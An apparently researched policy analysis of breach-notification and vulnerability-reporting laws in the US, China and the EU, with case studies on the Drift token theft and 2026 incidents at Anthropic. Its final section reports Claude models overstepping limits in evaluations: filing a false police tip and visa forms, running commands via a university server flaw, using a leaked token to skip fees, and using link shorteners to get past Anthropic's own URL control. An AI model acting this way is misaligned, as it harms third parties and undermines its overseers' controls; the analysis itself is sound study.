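Massachusetts goes further and forbids companies to describe the nature of the breach to residents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The state Attorney General's office asks companies to include that description in their reports to the office, according to its sample letter. Massachusetts's approach suits an embargo better than California's if the office keeps those reports private.

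### How the attacker used Drift

Drift is an AI chat product, owned by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies can connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. These are digital credentials that let one program access another without a password, and anyone who steals one can often get the same access.

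According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores code, between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and access keys that might open other systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

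The attacker used stolen tokens and did not have to trick the AI chatbot into doing anything. A chat program with no AI would have been just as exposed if it had stored the same tokens. EchoLeak, by contrast, required a model to follow an attacker's instructions. SecurityWeek reported Salesloft's view that the thefts did not result from a weakness in Drift. That seems right about the chatbot but a little generous to the product as a whole, since the attacker took the tokens from Drift's own cloud systems.

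AI products may be especially attractive to this kind of thief because an assistant is more useful when it can reach a company's other systems. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attacker also stole tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

Most of the 700 organisations probably did not have to notify anyone under the state laws. *Salesloft Drift AI Supply Chain Attack*, an alert from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, listed names, job titles, work email addresses and phone numbers among the data commonly taken. Many companies published notices anyway, and a website that tracks the victims, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, summarises statements from 31 of them. They may have done so because of their contracts, or because their customers would hear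 about the thefts regardless.

Two of the 31, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, run bug bounty programmes, so they hold reports of unfixed flaws in many other companies' products. Both said the attacker had not reached those reports. If the reports had been in Salesforce, the attacker could have ended hundreds of embargoes at once. The breach laws would not have required notice to anyone, because a flaw report is not usually personal information.

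### What one victim's letter revealed

OneDigital Investment Advisors, a financial firm, had Social Security numbers in some of its Salesforce records. The California copy of its *Notice of Data Event* (2026), dated 8 April 2026, names Salesforce and Drift, says that someone may have copied data between 12 and 18 August 2025, and attributes this to "a compromise of the Drift application". It does not mention tokens or GitHub, so an attacker would learn very little from it beyond the name of a product.

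Naming Drift did no harm by April, because Salesloft had explained the attack and finished its repairs months earlier. The same letter would have been riskier if the weakness had still been secret and unfixed. California's law did not require OneDigital to name Drift, but the company had an obvious reason to do so: it states twice in the letter that its own network was not compromised. Any customer in this position will be tempted to name the supplier.

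The version OneDigital (2026) sent to Massachusetts residents the same day has no section on what happened and mentions only "a third-party application". But anyone in Massachusetts can read the California version online, so when a company has to notify people in several states, the most detailed version determines how much the public learns.

Reporters also read these filings. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2026) listed 28,414 people as affected, and PLANSPONSOR's *OneDigital Latest to Warn Clients of Salesforce Data Breach* (2026) covered the filing the following week.

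Salesloft and Google had already published far more than any of these laws would have required. In August 2025 they listed the internet addresses the attacker had used and gave examples of the attacker's searches so that customers could check their own records. By then Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked the tokens for the Salesforce connection, and the details were much more useful to victims than to other attackers.

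### How late a notice can be

Salesforce warned OneDigital on 22 August 2025, 229 days before the date on the letter. The Maine page lists the date of discovery as 22 December, 107 days before the letter's date. OneDigital may have counted from when its review established that the data included personal information.

California had no fixed deadline when OneDigital received the warning. New York had a 30-day deadline and allows delay only if police request it, which the letter says they did not. OneDigital was not necessarily late, because it is unclear when it discovered the breach, and New York accepts notices that financial firms send under federal privacy rules in place of its own. But the example shows that a 30-day deadline can allow a long embargo if the company can choose a late starting date.

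A company that ignores New York's deadline in order to protect an embargo takes a moderate financial risk. A court can order it to compensate the people affected for their losses and, if it acted knowingly or recklessly, impose a penalty of up to $20 per missing notice, capped at $250,000.

### Whether an unfixed flaw at a supplier justifies delay

Both states allow a delay if a law enforcement agency determines that the notice would impede a criminal investigation. The agency might decide this if it were watching an attacker who was still using the flaw, but a supplier's lack of a fix is not enough. Neither law limits how long the delay can last. A delay is also easier to obtain under these laws than under the SEC's rule, which requires a decision by the US Attorney General.

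California's other ground for delay is more promising. A company may delay its notice where necessary to determine how far the breach extended and to "restore the reasonable integrity of the data system". Suppose a thief used an AI assistant to take a hospital's patient records, and the assistant's developer needs two months to fix the flaw. The law does not define "the data system", so the hospital could argue that the term includes the developer's system, because the thief got in through it, and that the system's integrity is not restored until the flaw is fixed.

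This argument is fairly weak. The delay has to be necessary for the repair, and a letter telling patients that someone has their records rarely interferes with that work. The hospital could also restore its own system by disconnecting the assistant. Its best argument would be that naming the assistant could attract new attacks that interfere with the repair, but the letter could leave out the name.

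In practice, determining the scope of the breach is a stronger reason for delay. Someone has to work out which records the thief took and whose information the records contained, and OneDigital called its review "thorough and time-intensive". This work may give the supplier time to finish its fix, as it may under the SEC's rule.

The supplier cannot use this ground. California applies it only to the duty to tell residents. The supplier's duty to tell its customers is in a separate part of the law, where only the police can authorise a delay. The developer in the example would therefore have to tell the hospital about the theft immediately, even if it wanted to keep the flaw secret.

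New York used to allow delay on a similar ground, but the December 2024 amendment removed it. An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2024), shows the deleted words. An unfixed flaw at a supplier therefore does not justify delaying notice in New York, although the notice need not describe the incident. A company with customers in both states gains little from California's extra time, because it must still notify its New York customers without that delay, and they can tell others.

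### The supplier has the fix and its customers have the deadlines

Salesloft's customers depended on the company to tell them what had happened as well as to fix it. They could not have discovered the break-in at its GitHub account themselves, and Salesloft did not publicly explain it until 6 September. Its first notice, on 20 August, said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Eight days later, Google found that the attacker had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised every Drift customer to treat all its tokens as potentially compromised.

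Some customers had to discover their exposure themselves. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that the thefts had affected it, but it investigated and found one exposed email account. For such a company, the date of discovery depends on how much it doubts its supplier's initial description of the incident.

Salesforce warned another customer, OneDigital, on 22 August. It warned Validity on 29 August, according to Validity's *Security Incident Notification* (2025). If California's current rule had applied to both companies, their notices would have been due on 21 and 28 September. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, but the security firm Mandiant did not finish its investigation and repairs until 30 September, after both notices would have been due.

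The timing mattered little in this case because revoking a token takes effect quickly, and Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked the tokens for the Salesforce connection by 20 August, before any customer's notice could have been due. Customers that had connected Drift to other services with their own keys were told to cancel those keys themselves, so they controlled a small part of the fix. If the flaw had been in the model and Salesloft had needed three months to retrain it, every customer's 30-day notice deadline could have passed before the flaw was fixed.

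The laws also require whichever company maintains the data to warn customers. For the Salesforce records, that was arguably Salesforce, although its own platform had no flaw. Salesloft may have had no such duty because it held only the tokens. It did notify the customers it knew were affected, but another supplier in the same position might leave that to someone else.

A supplier that has promised a finder an embargo should send its customers a short incident description that satisfies California's law without naming the product, and ask them to use it. They don't have to agree unless their contracts require it. With several hundred customers, each taking advice from its own lawyers, at least one will probably name the product.

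## Laws that require reports of unfixed flaws: China and the European Union

Under the US laws, a company usually reveals a flaw only when it explains an incident. China and the European Union require reports about the flaw itself, China even if nobody has exploited it and the EU once attackers have started to. These two laws offer the most direct evidence on whether telling a government about an unfixed flaw exposes it.

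### China's two-day rule

China's rule on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021 and covers hardware and software. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the report must give the product's name, model and version, the vulnerability's technical characteristics, and the harm it could do. The company may have to send the report before its engineers have confirmed the problem.

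China's rules place finders under an embargo. A finder may not publish a vulnerability before the product's maker has dealt with it, according to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). A finder who thinks the public needs to know sooner must assess the case with the maker and report it to the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which then handle publication. Finders also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker, so a finder in China who was ignored by a foreign developer could not turn to CERT/CC for help.

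The rule encourages but does not require outside finders to tell the government. This makes little practical difference, because a finder who tells the maker starts the maker's two-day deadline to report the flaw.

If this rule had applied to EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, Microsoft would have had to describe it to the ministry by early February 2025, roughly three months before the final fix. The US laws did not require Microsoft to report anything in that time.

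The fines were small in 2021. Duan and Xie give a range of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (then about $8,000 to $77,000) for a company that refused to correct a violation or caused serious consequences. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, so those figures may be out of date. The rule is still in force, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists it among China's current cybersecurity laws.

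### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. In late November 2021, a researcher at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found a severe flaw in it, which let an attacker take over a program by getting it to log a particular piece of text. The researcher followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, the US non-profit that maintains Log4j.

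A month later, the ministry suspended the subsidiary Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the reason was "apparently" that Alibaba had not reported the flaw directly and promptly to the ministry.

Alibaba may not have broken the rule. Duan and Xie read the two-day duty as falling on the company that provides the product, and Log4j was Apache's product. Alibaba may still have had a duty to report because it used Log4j in its own products. The ministry did not need to prove a breach to suspend a partner. After the suspension, a cautious Chinese company would report any serious flaw to the ministry at once, whoever made the product.

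### Whether the reports reach state hackers

The ministry has to pass the reports to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced what happens next. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and distributes its contents to a list of partner organisations. These include:

- the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service
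- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence

This is good evidence that people who work on hacking have access to the reports, but the evidence that they use them is weaker. Cary and Del Rosso infer that they do, arguing that such organisations would be negligent not to, but they do not trace any particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack.

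They also cite a 2022 report in which Microsoft found that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days (flaws that have no patch yet) and called the increase a "likely" result of the rule. The rule was then about a year old, and Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is too little to show a trend. The hackers could also have been finding or buying more flaws themselves.

China's earlier conduct makes the inference more plausible. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future compared publication dates in a different database, CNNVD, which the Ministry of State Security runs. It concluded that the ministry had probably held back serious vulnerabilities while its hackers used them. Reports to CNNVD were voluntary, so the case shows what the intelligence service was willing to do with a flaw but is not evidence about the new channel.

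Fewer reports also seem to reach the companies that could fix the flaws. From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations. In 2022 it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if the ministry had been telling manufacturers about the flaws, the entries would have appeared once patches came out. At least one foreign company that was filing its own vulnerabilities with the ministry told them that the ministry sent it none of the flaws other people had found in its products. The company had also seen a sharp fall in reports from China. Some researchers may have stopped looking for flaws or reporting them, which would also explain the drop and would still leave manufacturers with fewer reports.

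The reporting requirement may also help defenders. If Chinese security firms can read the ministry's reports, they can write rules to detect an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso think this would be a significant advantage over the US system, but they could not confirm that the firms have access to the reports.

Overall, it seems likely that some compulsory reports have ended up helping Chinese state hackers, though nobody has publicly documented a case.

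The Chinese authorities are interested in AI flaws. In an April bulletin, CNNVD reported a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). TMTPost's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that in November, 18 of the platforms through which finders report flaws signed a pact on how they collect, assess, handle and publish vulnerabilities. The ministry's own reporting platform organised the pact.

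### Microsoft's cut in advance notice

Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products through its Active Protections Program, so they can update their own software to block attacks. In July 2025, attackers widely exploited flaws in Microsoft's document-sharing software, SharePoint. Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked the details.

That month Microsoft restricted what some members receive. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) cites a spokesman who said the limits apply in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. These members used to get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that they now get only a general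 written description.

The SharePoint attacks are weak evidence about the reporting rule. Even if there was a leak, it could have come from one dishonest employee without any report to a ministry. It is also doubtful that a security firm has to report a flaw in Microsoft's product, for the same reason that Alibaba's duty was doubtful.

Microsoft chose to tell companies less because of the law they operate under, and their customers now have a little less protection against new attacks. A reporting law can therefore damage private cooperation even if the government never misuses a report. The EU now requires reports too, but only of flaws in a manufacturer's own products, so a German security firm that received Microsoft's warning would not have to file a report.

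### The EU's 24-hour rule

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of what it calls products with digital elements. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, while most of the rest applies from December 2027. A manufacturer must report when it becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines, and the Act sets out what each stage must contain:

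| Stage | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | That attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, and the EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | General information about the product, the vulnerability and the exploit; what the manufacturer has done and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | A description of the vulnerability, its severity and impact; anything known about the attacker; details of the fix |

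The law firm Freshfields explains that a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A finder's good-faith test does not count. EchoLeak would not have counted either, since Microsoft knew of no attack, so EU law would have allowed the embargo to run its full length.

The staged deadlines suit an embargo fairly well, because the manufacturer must quickly report that something is wrong but can usually leave out the full description until users have some protection. They suit AI flaws less well, because the 14 days start once there is a mitigation, even if there is no fix yet. If a developer adds a filter that stops most attacks and then spends two months retraining the model, it may have to provide the full description while some attacks still work.

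Manufacturers must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security. The final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, whether or not a fix exists, and must cover the threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. If attackers cause a severe incident by exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer may therefore have to report details of the flaw before it is fixed, despite the slower schedule for vulnerabilities.

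The Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about an actively exploited vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves, but it sets no deadline in hours for doing so. This duty is probably a greater risk to an embargo than the filing is, because users don't have to keep the information secret.

### The experts' objections

The draft Act already had the 24-hour deadline. In June 2023, EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), a letter from a group of organisations, warned that dozens of government agencies could end up holding real-time databases of software with unfixed vulnerabilities. A second letter followed in October. According to the digital rights group EFF, its 56 signatories included experts from Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab.

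The October letter, which appears in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), made three main objections. Governments might use the reports for spying, since the draft did not forbid it and few EU countries had transparent oversight. Attackers might steal the reports from a government. Manufacturers might become less willing to hear from finders if each finder's report triggered many notifications.

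The Chinese evidence supports the first fear, though the EU has no central intelligence service that would receive the reports. The 2024 intrusion at CISA lends some support to the second, although CISA found no sign that the attacker took any data. The letter also argued that "even the knowledge of a vulnerability's existence is sufficient" for a skilled person to reconstruct it. That was a bold claim in 2023, but it is more plausible now that AI can do the searching. In 2025, however, Google's own Project Zero began announcing the existence of unfixed flaws, so security experts disagree about how dangerous such announcements are.

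The third objection is weaker. The duty applies only when there is evidence of a malicious attack, so a finder's report does not trigger it by itself. The report could still prompt a manufacturer to search its records and find such evidence. A manufacturer that would rather not know might then discourage finders, but this would leave its customers exposed to any attack already under way.

The signatories wanted lawmakers to delete the duty. Failing that, they asked for:

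- an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks
- reports only once a fix or other mitigation was public, and within 72 hours of that
- an exclusion for good-faith research
- a reference to ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure

### What the lawmakers kept and changed

The final Act, which the EU adopted in October 2024, partly addresses the letter. Manufacturers must still report within 24 hours, whether or not a fix exists, but the full description of an exploited vulnerability is normally due only after a fix is available. Lawmakers limited the duty to malicious exploitation, which excludes good-faith research. The Act does not appear to contain the ban on intelligence use. CIRCIA, the US law, is stricter on this point because its list of permitted uses leaves out foreign intelligence.

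The manufacturer files a report once, through a single platform, and it goes to one national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team must normally forward it without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available, which could mean all 27 member states for a popular app. But lawmakers gave officials a way to limit who sees a report.

The team may delay sharing the report for as long as is strictly necessary. *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform*, as published by Springlex, expressly allows this when the vulnerability is under a coordinated disclosure procedure. The team must then tell ENISA why it is withholding the report and when it expects to share it. None of the US laws lists an embargo as a reason for officials to withhold a report.

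The European Commission's later *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions for delay. The unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu summarises the grounds as the sensitivity of the information, doubts about whether a receiving team can keep it secure, and a problem with the platform itself. The second ground is a sensible response to the danger that an attacker will target the recipient with the weakest security. According to the copy of the regulation published by IBF Solutions, the team sending the information is allowed to delay but not required to, so a finder who has promised 90 days of silence has no guarantee of a delay.

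In "particularly exceptional circumstances", a manufacturer can also ask that ENISA receive only limited information until the national team releases the rest. cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (2026) notes that the national team makes the decision and that the option does not cover severe incidents. If a state attacker stole a company's list of unfixed flaws, as happened at F5, the company would probably be reporting a severe incident and could not use the option. The request does not pause any deadline.

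### The reporting platform since September

The platform was ready only just in time. On 4 September, one week before the duty began, ENISA published the list of national teams that would receive reports. Three days later it had still not published the platform's address, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026). The platform was live by 14 September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

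ENISA has kept revising its instructions, and updated its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on 15 October. It is not yet clear how many reports manufacturers have filed, how often national teams have agreed to delay sharing, or whether any report has leaked. Even with good figures, three months would be a short time to judge the rules. A leak could also stay hidden for a long time, because at least one attacker is already using each reported flaw, and an attack based on a leaked report would look much like the earlier one.

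### Whether the Act covers AI products

The Act covers many AI products, though not all. It applies to products with digital elements, defined as any software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions" (Springlex, 2026). The Commission's examples include apps and computer programmes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A coding agent that people install, or a chatbot's phone app, would seem to qualify. So would the model behind it, if the model runs on the developer's servers and the app cannot work without it. Lawmakers evidently expected the Act to cover some AI systems, because it has a separate article on products that are also high-risk AI systems.

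A chatbot that people can use only through a website is probably outside the Act, which generally leaves stand-alone online services to other EU laws. This exclusion may not matter much for the largest developers, because they usually offer the same model through a website and an app, so a flaw in the model also affects the app.

Models that anyone can download are harder to classify. The Act defines software as computer code, and a model's weights are numbers. The Act also excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A developer that sells weights with the code to run them would struggle to argue that it has no product, but one that posts only the weights, free of charge, has a better argument.

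Whether a flaw must be reported also depends on its type. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which should include a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in an email. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, it is much less clear that the developer has a cybersecurity vulnerability to report. A model that deceives its developer with no attacker involved would not be an actively exploited vulnerability. California, New York and Illinois might require a report of that deception even though the EU's vulnerability rule would not.

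### How far the evidence applies to the US

The table compares what each law requires while a flaw is unfixed.

| Law | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Technical detail due before a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rule | The company learns of a vulnerability in its product | 2 days | Product, version and technical characteristics |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The company becomes aware of active exploitation | 24 hours, then 72 | General nature of the vulnerability and exploit |
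| CIRCIA, as proposed | A reasonable belief that a covered cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours | Product, version, the attacker's methods and traces of the attack, as far as known |
| State AI laws | A critical safety incident | 72 hours or 15 days | A short and plain statement |

The event that starts CIRCIA's deadline is much closer to the EU law's trigger than to China's, but the technical detail CIRCIA requires is closer to what China requires. CIRCIA and China's law both require a fairly full account of the flaw before anyone has fixed it. The Chinese evidence is therefore more relevant to CIRCIA than to the state AI laws, whose reports could be too vague to help a hacker.

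Even so, the Chinese experience is a poor guide to how CISA would behave. China's ministry collects flaws that attackers may not yet know about, which are the ones an intelligence service wants. A CIRCIA report describes a flaw that someone has already used and that defenders may soon be watching for. CISA's job is also defence. The main lesson from China is that who eventually gets a report matters more than who receives it first, so much depends on whether the other federal agencies that receive CIRCIA reports respect the limits on their use.

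Cary and Del Rosso advised the US not to copy China. They argued that requiring companies to give CISA every vulnerability they give the Chinese ministry would achieve nothing, because the US government cannot defend private networks and because companies patch quickly. They cited Mandiant's figure of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019. This is a good argument against requiring companies to report unexploited flaws in ordinary software.

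It applies less well to flaws in AI models, which can take months to fix. EchoLeak took more than three. A government would have longer to warn people, but attackers could also use a stolen report for longer. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, but the answer probably depends, as with CISA's warnings under CIRCIA, on whether users can protect themselves without the developer's help.

The EU's experience should eventually be a better guide for the US, because its law also requires reports only after an attack and sends them to agencies whose main job is defence. For now, the US can learn more from the law's design than from its record. CISA still has to write CIRCIA's principles on sharing vulnerabilities, and it could follow the EU by naming coordinated disclosure as a reason to delay sharing. Copying the EU's postponed description of the flaw would be harder, because Congress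 requires CIRCIA reports to describe the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited.

US developers with European customers cannot wait for CISA to decide. If attackers exploit a flaw in an American coding agent also sold in Europe, the developer must warn European officials within 24 hours, two days before a CIRCIA report on the same discovery would be due. So an embargo between an American finder and an American developer can already depend on a decision by a national team in Europe.

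## Three events at AI developers in 2026

Several of these laws did not yet apply when the events below became public, between October and December 2026. New York's and Illinois's AI laws take effect on 1 January 2027, CIRCIA still has no final rule, and Item 1.05, the SEC's four-day rule, has applied to Anthropic only since 18 November. California's SB 53 and the state breach notification laws already applied. Testing each event against all of these laws is still useful because similar events next year will fall under more of them.

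### Claude's actions on real websites

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings, and submitted a false one. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which described "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The model left the name and contact fields empty. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic.

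Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. The next day it told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. On 9 October the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the behaviour into four kinds:

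| What Claude did | Whose restriction it got around | Did it deceive Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Used a flaw in a script to run commands on a university's server | The university's | No |
| Submitted sensitive forms, including the false tip | Nobody's, in the case of the tip | No, though the tip could have deceived the police |
| Queried a state agency's database without paying the fee | The agency's | No |
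| Shortened web addresses to get past a length limit in its own tools | Anthropic's | Arguably |

Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact. Its instructions had barred the model from actions such as creating accounts, making purchases and entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. The police took the episode more seriously and criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

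Nobody was hurt, so whether any of this was a critical safety incident depends on the deception category. Slashdot quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude submitted forms it shouldn't have during internal use and during two general evaluations, one of computer use and one of long tasks. The category excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but that exclusion would not have applied because neither the evaluations nor the internal use was designed to elicit deception.

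The false tip to the police doesn't meet the definition, which requires that the model deceive its developer. The category also covers only frontier models, and Anthropic may have trained Haiku, a small model, with too little computing power for it to qualify.

The use of shortened addresses comes closest to a reportable incident. Some of Claude's tools for reading web pages limit the length of the address it can request, partly to stop it from using long addresses to inject commands into other people's systems. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, got around the limit with free link-shortening services. This defeated one of Anthropic's own controls, and a short link disguises where it leads. But getting past a limit does not necessarily deceive the people who set it. The model's behaviour would also have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and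 reading a web page through a shortened link seems to fall well short of that. Anthropic would have had good grounds for deciding that it had nothing to report.

Anthropic had also reported more serious incidents in July and September, from tests of its models' hacking skills. These make a stronger case on risk, because Claude took offensive actions, but a weaker one on deception, because Anthropic found that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". That finding is Anthropic's judgement of its own model, but SB 53 leaves the first decision to the developer.

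The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 fits the shortened links better because a control incident does not require deception. The uninstructed action must still be significant, and Anthropic could have disputed whether it was.

### The two-month delay

Anthropic messaged the police 81 days after the false tip. It is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip in its records, and under most of these laws the date of discovery determines whether a report is late. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that is slow to read its logs can legally report an incident long after it happened.

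The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly said of the July incidents that when an AI agent causes harm in somebody else's system, the records that explain it may belong to the agent's developer, which may not look at them unless an outsider gives it a reason. The Philadelphia police could not have given Anthropic a reason to check, because their website had filtered out the tip before they saw it.

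The police had a reasonable complaint, but none of the reporting laws required Anthropic to tell them. Even SB 53's 24-hour rule, which could lead a developer to call the police, applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger.

On 9 October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies must notify it of security incidents and fix them (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced the declaration to the visa applications. A week later, the task force repeated its demand and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

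The task force called the process "not optional", but Aydogan notes that its statement included no enforcement mechanism or penalties. A statement to a news site probably cannot create a legal duty on its own. A company that sells to the federal government would probably comply anyway, and might give officials details of an unfixed flaw without the protections CIRCIA attaches to a report.

### Flaws that Claude found by accident

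In two of the cases, Anthropic became the finder of a flaw, apparently without intending to. In one, Claude was trying to run a public tool on a university's website, got an error, and found a flaw that let it run commands on the server. In the other, Claude Mythos 5 learned from an archived web page that a state agency's public dashboard gave an access token to any visitor. It requested a token and used it to get data that the agency charged for.

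Anthropic handled these much as a careful finder would. It notified the agencies, left the organisations unnamed at their request and "to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems", and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. The description of the token is still specific enough for someone to look for state dashboards that work the same way, especially with an AI model. This would not matter if the agency had already fixed the problem.

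Not all of the names stayed secret. The Philadelphia police issued a statement on the day of the report, and a State Department official described the visa applications. This did no harm because their forms were public anyway, but a finder cannot assume that an organisation will stay anonymous just because it asked to.

The university may separately have had to decide whether the law required it to report the incident. Claude ran commands on its server without permission, which is unauthorised access even if it did so only to use a public tool. State laws would require a breach notice only if Claude had reached the kinds of personal information they list, and nothing suggests that it did. The incident would probably be too minor to report under CIRCIA's proposed rule. If it had been serious, the rule's exclusion for good-faith research would not have applied, because the university had not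 asked anyone to test its server.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral is a cybersecurity startup whose founders used to work for DOGE, the Trump administration's defunct cost-cutting office. It used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems, and in less than 12 hours they found one through flaws in third-party administration and sales software. The data they reached included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which cites a Cathedral report seen by The Washington Post. Cathedral told Anthropic what it had done, and the story was public by 26 October, when *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) was published.

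Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited information in its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said they had not accessed its source code, model weights or people's conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral contacted the company, and it blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

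According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, and accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty programme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Anthropic also thought Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

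### Whether a researcher's intrusion can start a deadline

It can, because good intentions matter little under these laws. Most of them depend on whether the intruder had permission and what the intruder accessed.

By accusing Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, Anthropic strengthens the argument that the intrusion was unauthorised, and so that Anthropic may have had something to report. It would have had fewer legal worries if it had agreed that Cathedral's work was within the rules. Cathedral's defence doesn't settle whether the intrusion was authorised, because a researcher can follow the profession's standards without having the owner's permission. It is also not clear that Anthropic could permit attacks on its suppliers' software.

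State breach laws exempt good-faith access by a company's agent, but Anthropic could hardly describe a researcher who broke its bounty rules as its agent, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. Whether a notice is required then depends on what Cathedral's agents saw. Customers' names and work email addresses do not require one, and "account details" would matter only if they included something like a password.

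The staff records are a more likely problem. A salary on its own is not on the states' lists, but human resources systems often hold Social Security numbers, and employees and job applicants are entitled to a breach notice, as customers are. Access to the data is enough in New York, while California requires acquisition. This difference matters less when the intruder is an AI agent, because an agent usually keeps a log of what it reads, so reading a record may also copy it.

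Many states, though not California, excuse a company from sending notices if harm is unlikely. A researcher's promise to delete the data would help show that harm is unlikely.

If Anthropic had to notify anyone in California, it had 30 days from discovering the intrusion to do so. It discovered the intrusion by 26 October at the latest, so the letters would have been due by 25 November. The state's Attorney General would receive a sample letter only if more than 500 Californians were notified, and possibly not until 10 December. The lack of a notice on the Attorney General's public website in early December would therefore be weak evidence that no letters were sent.

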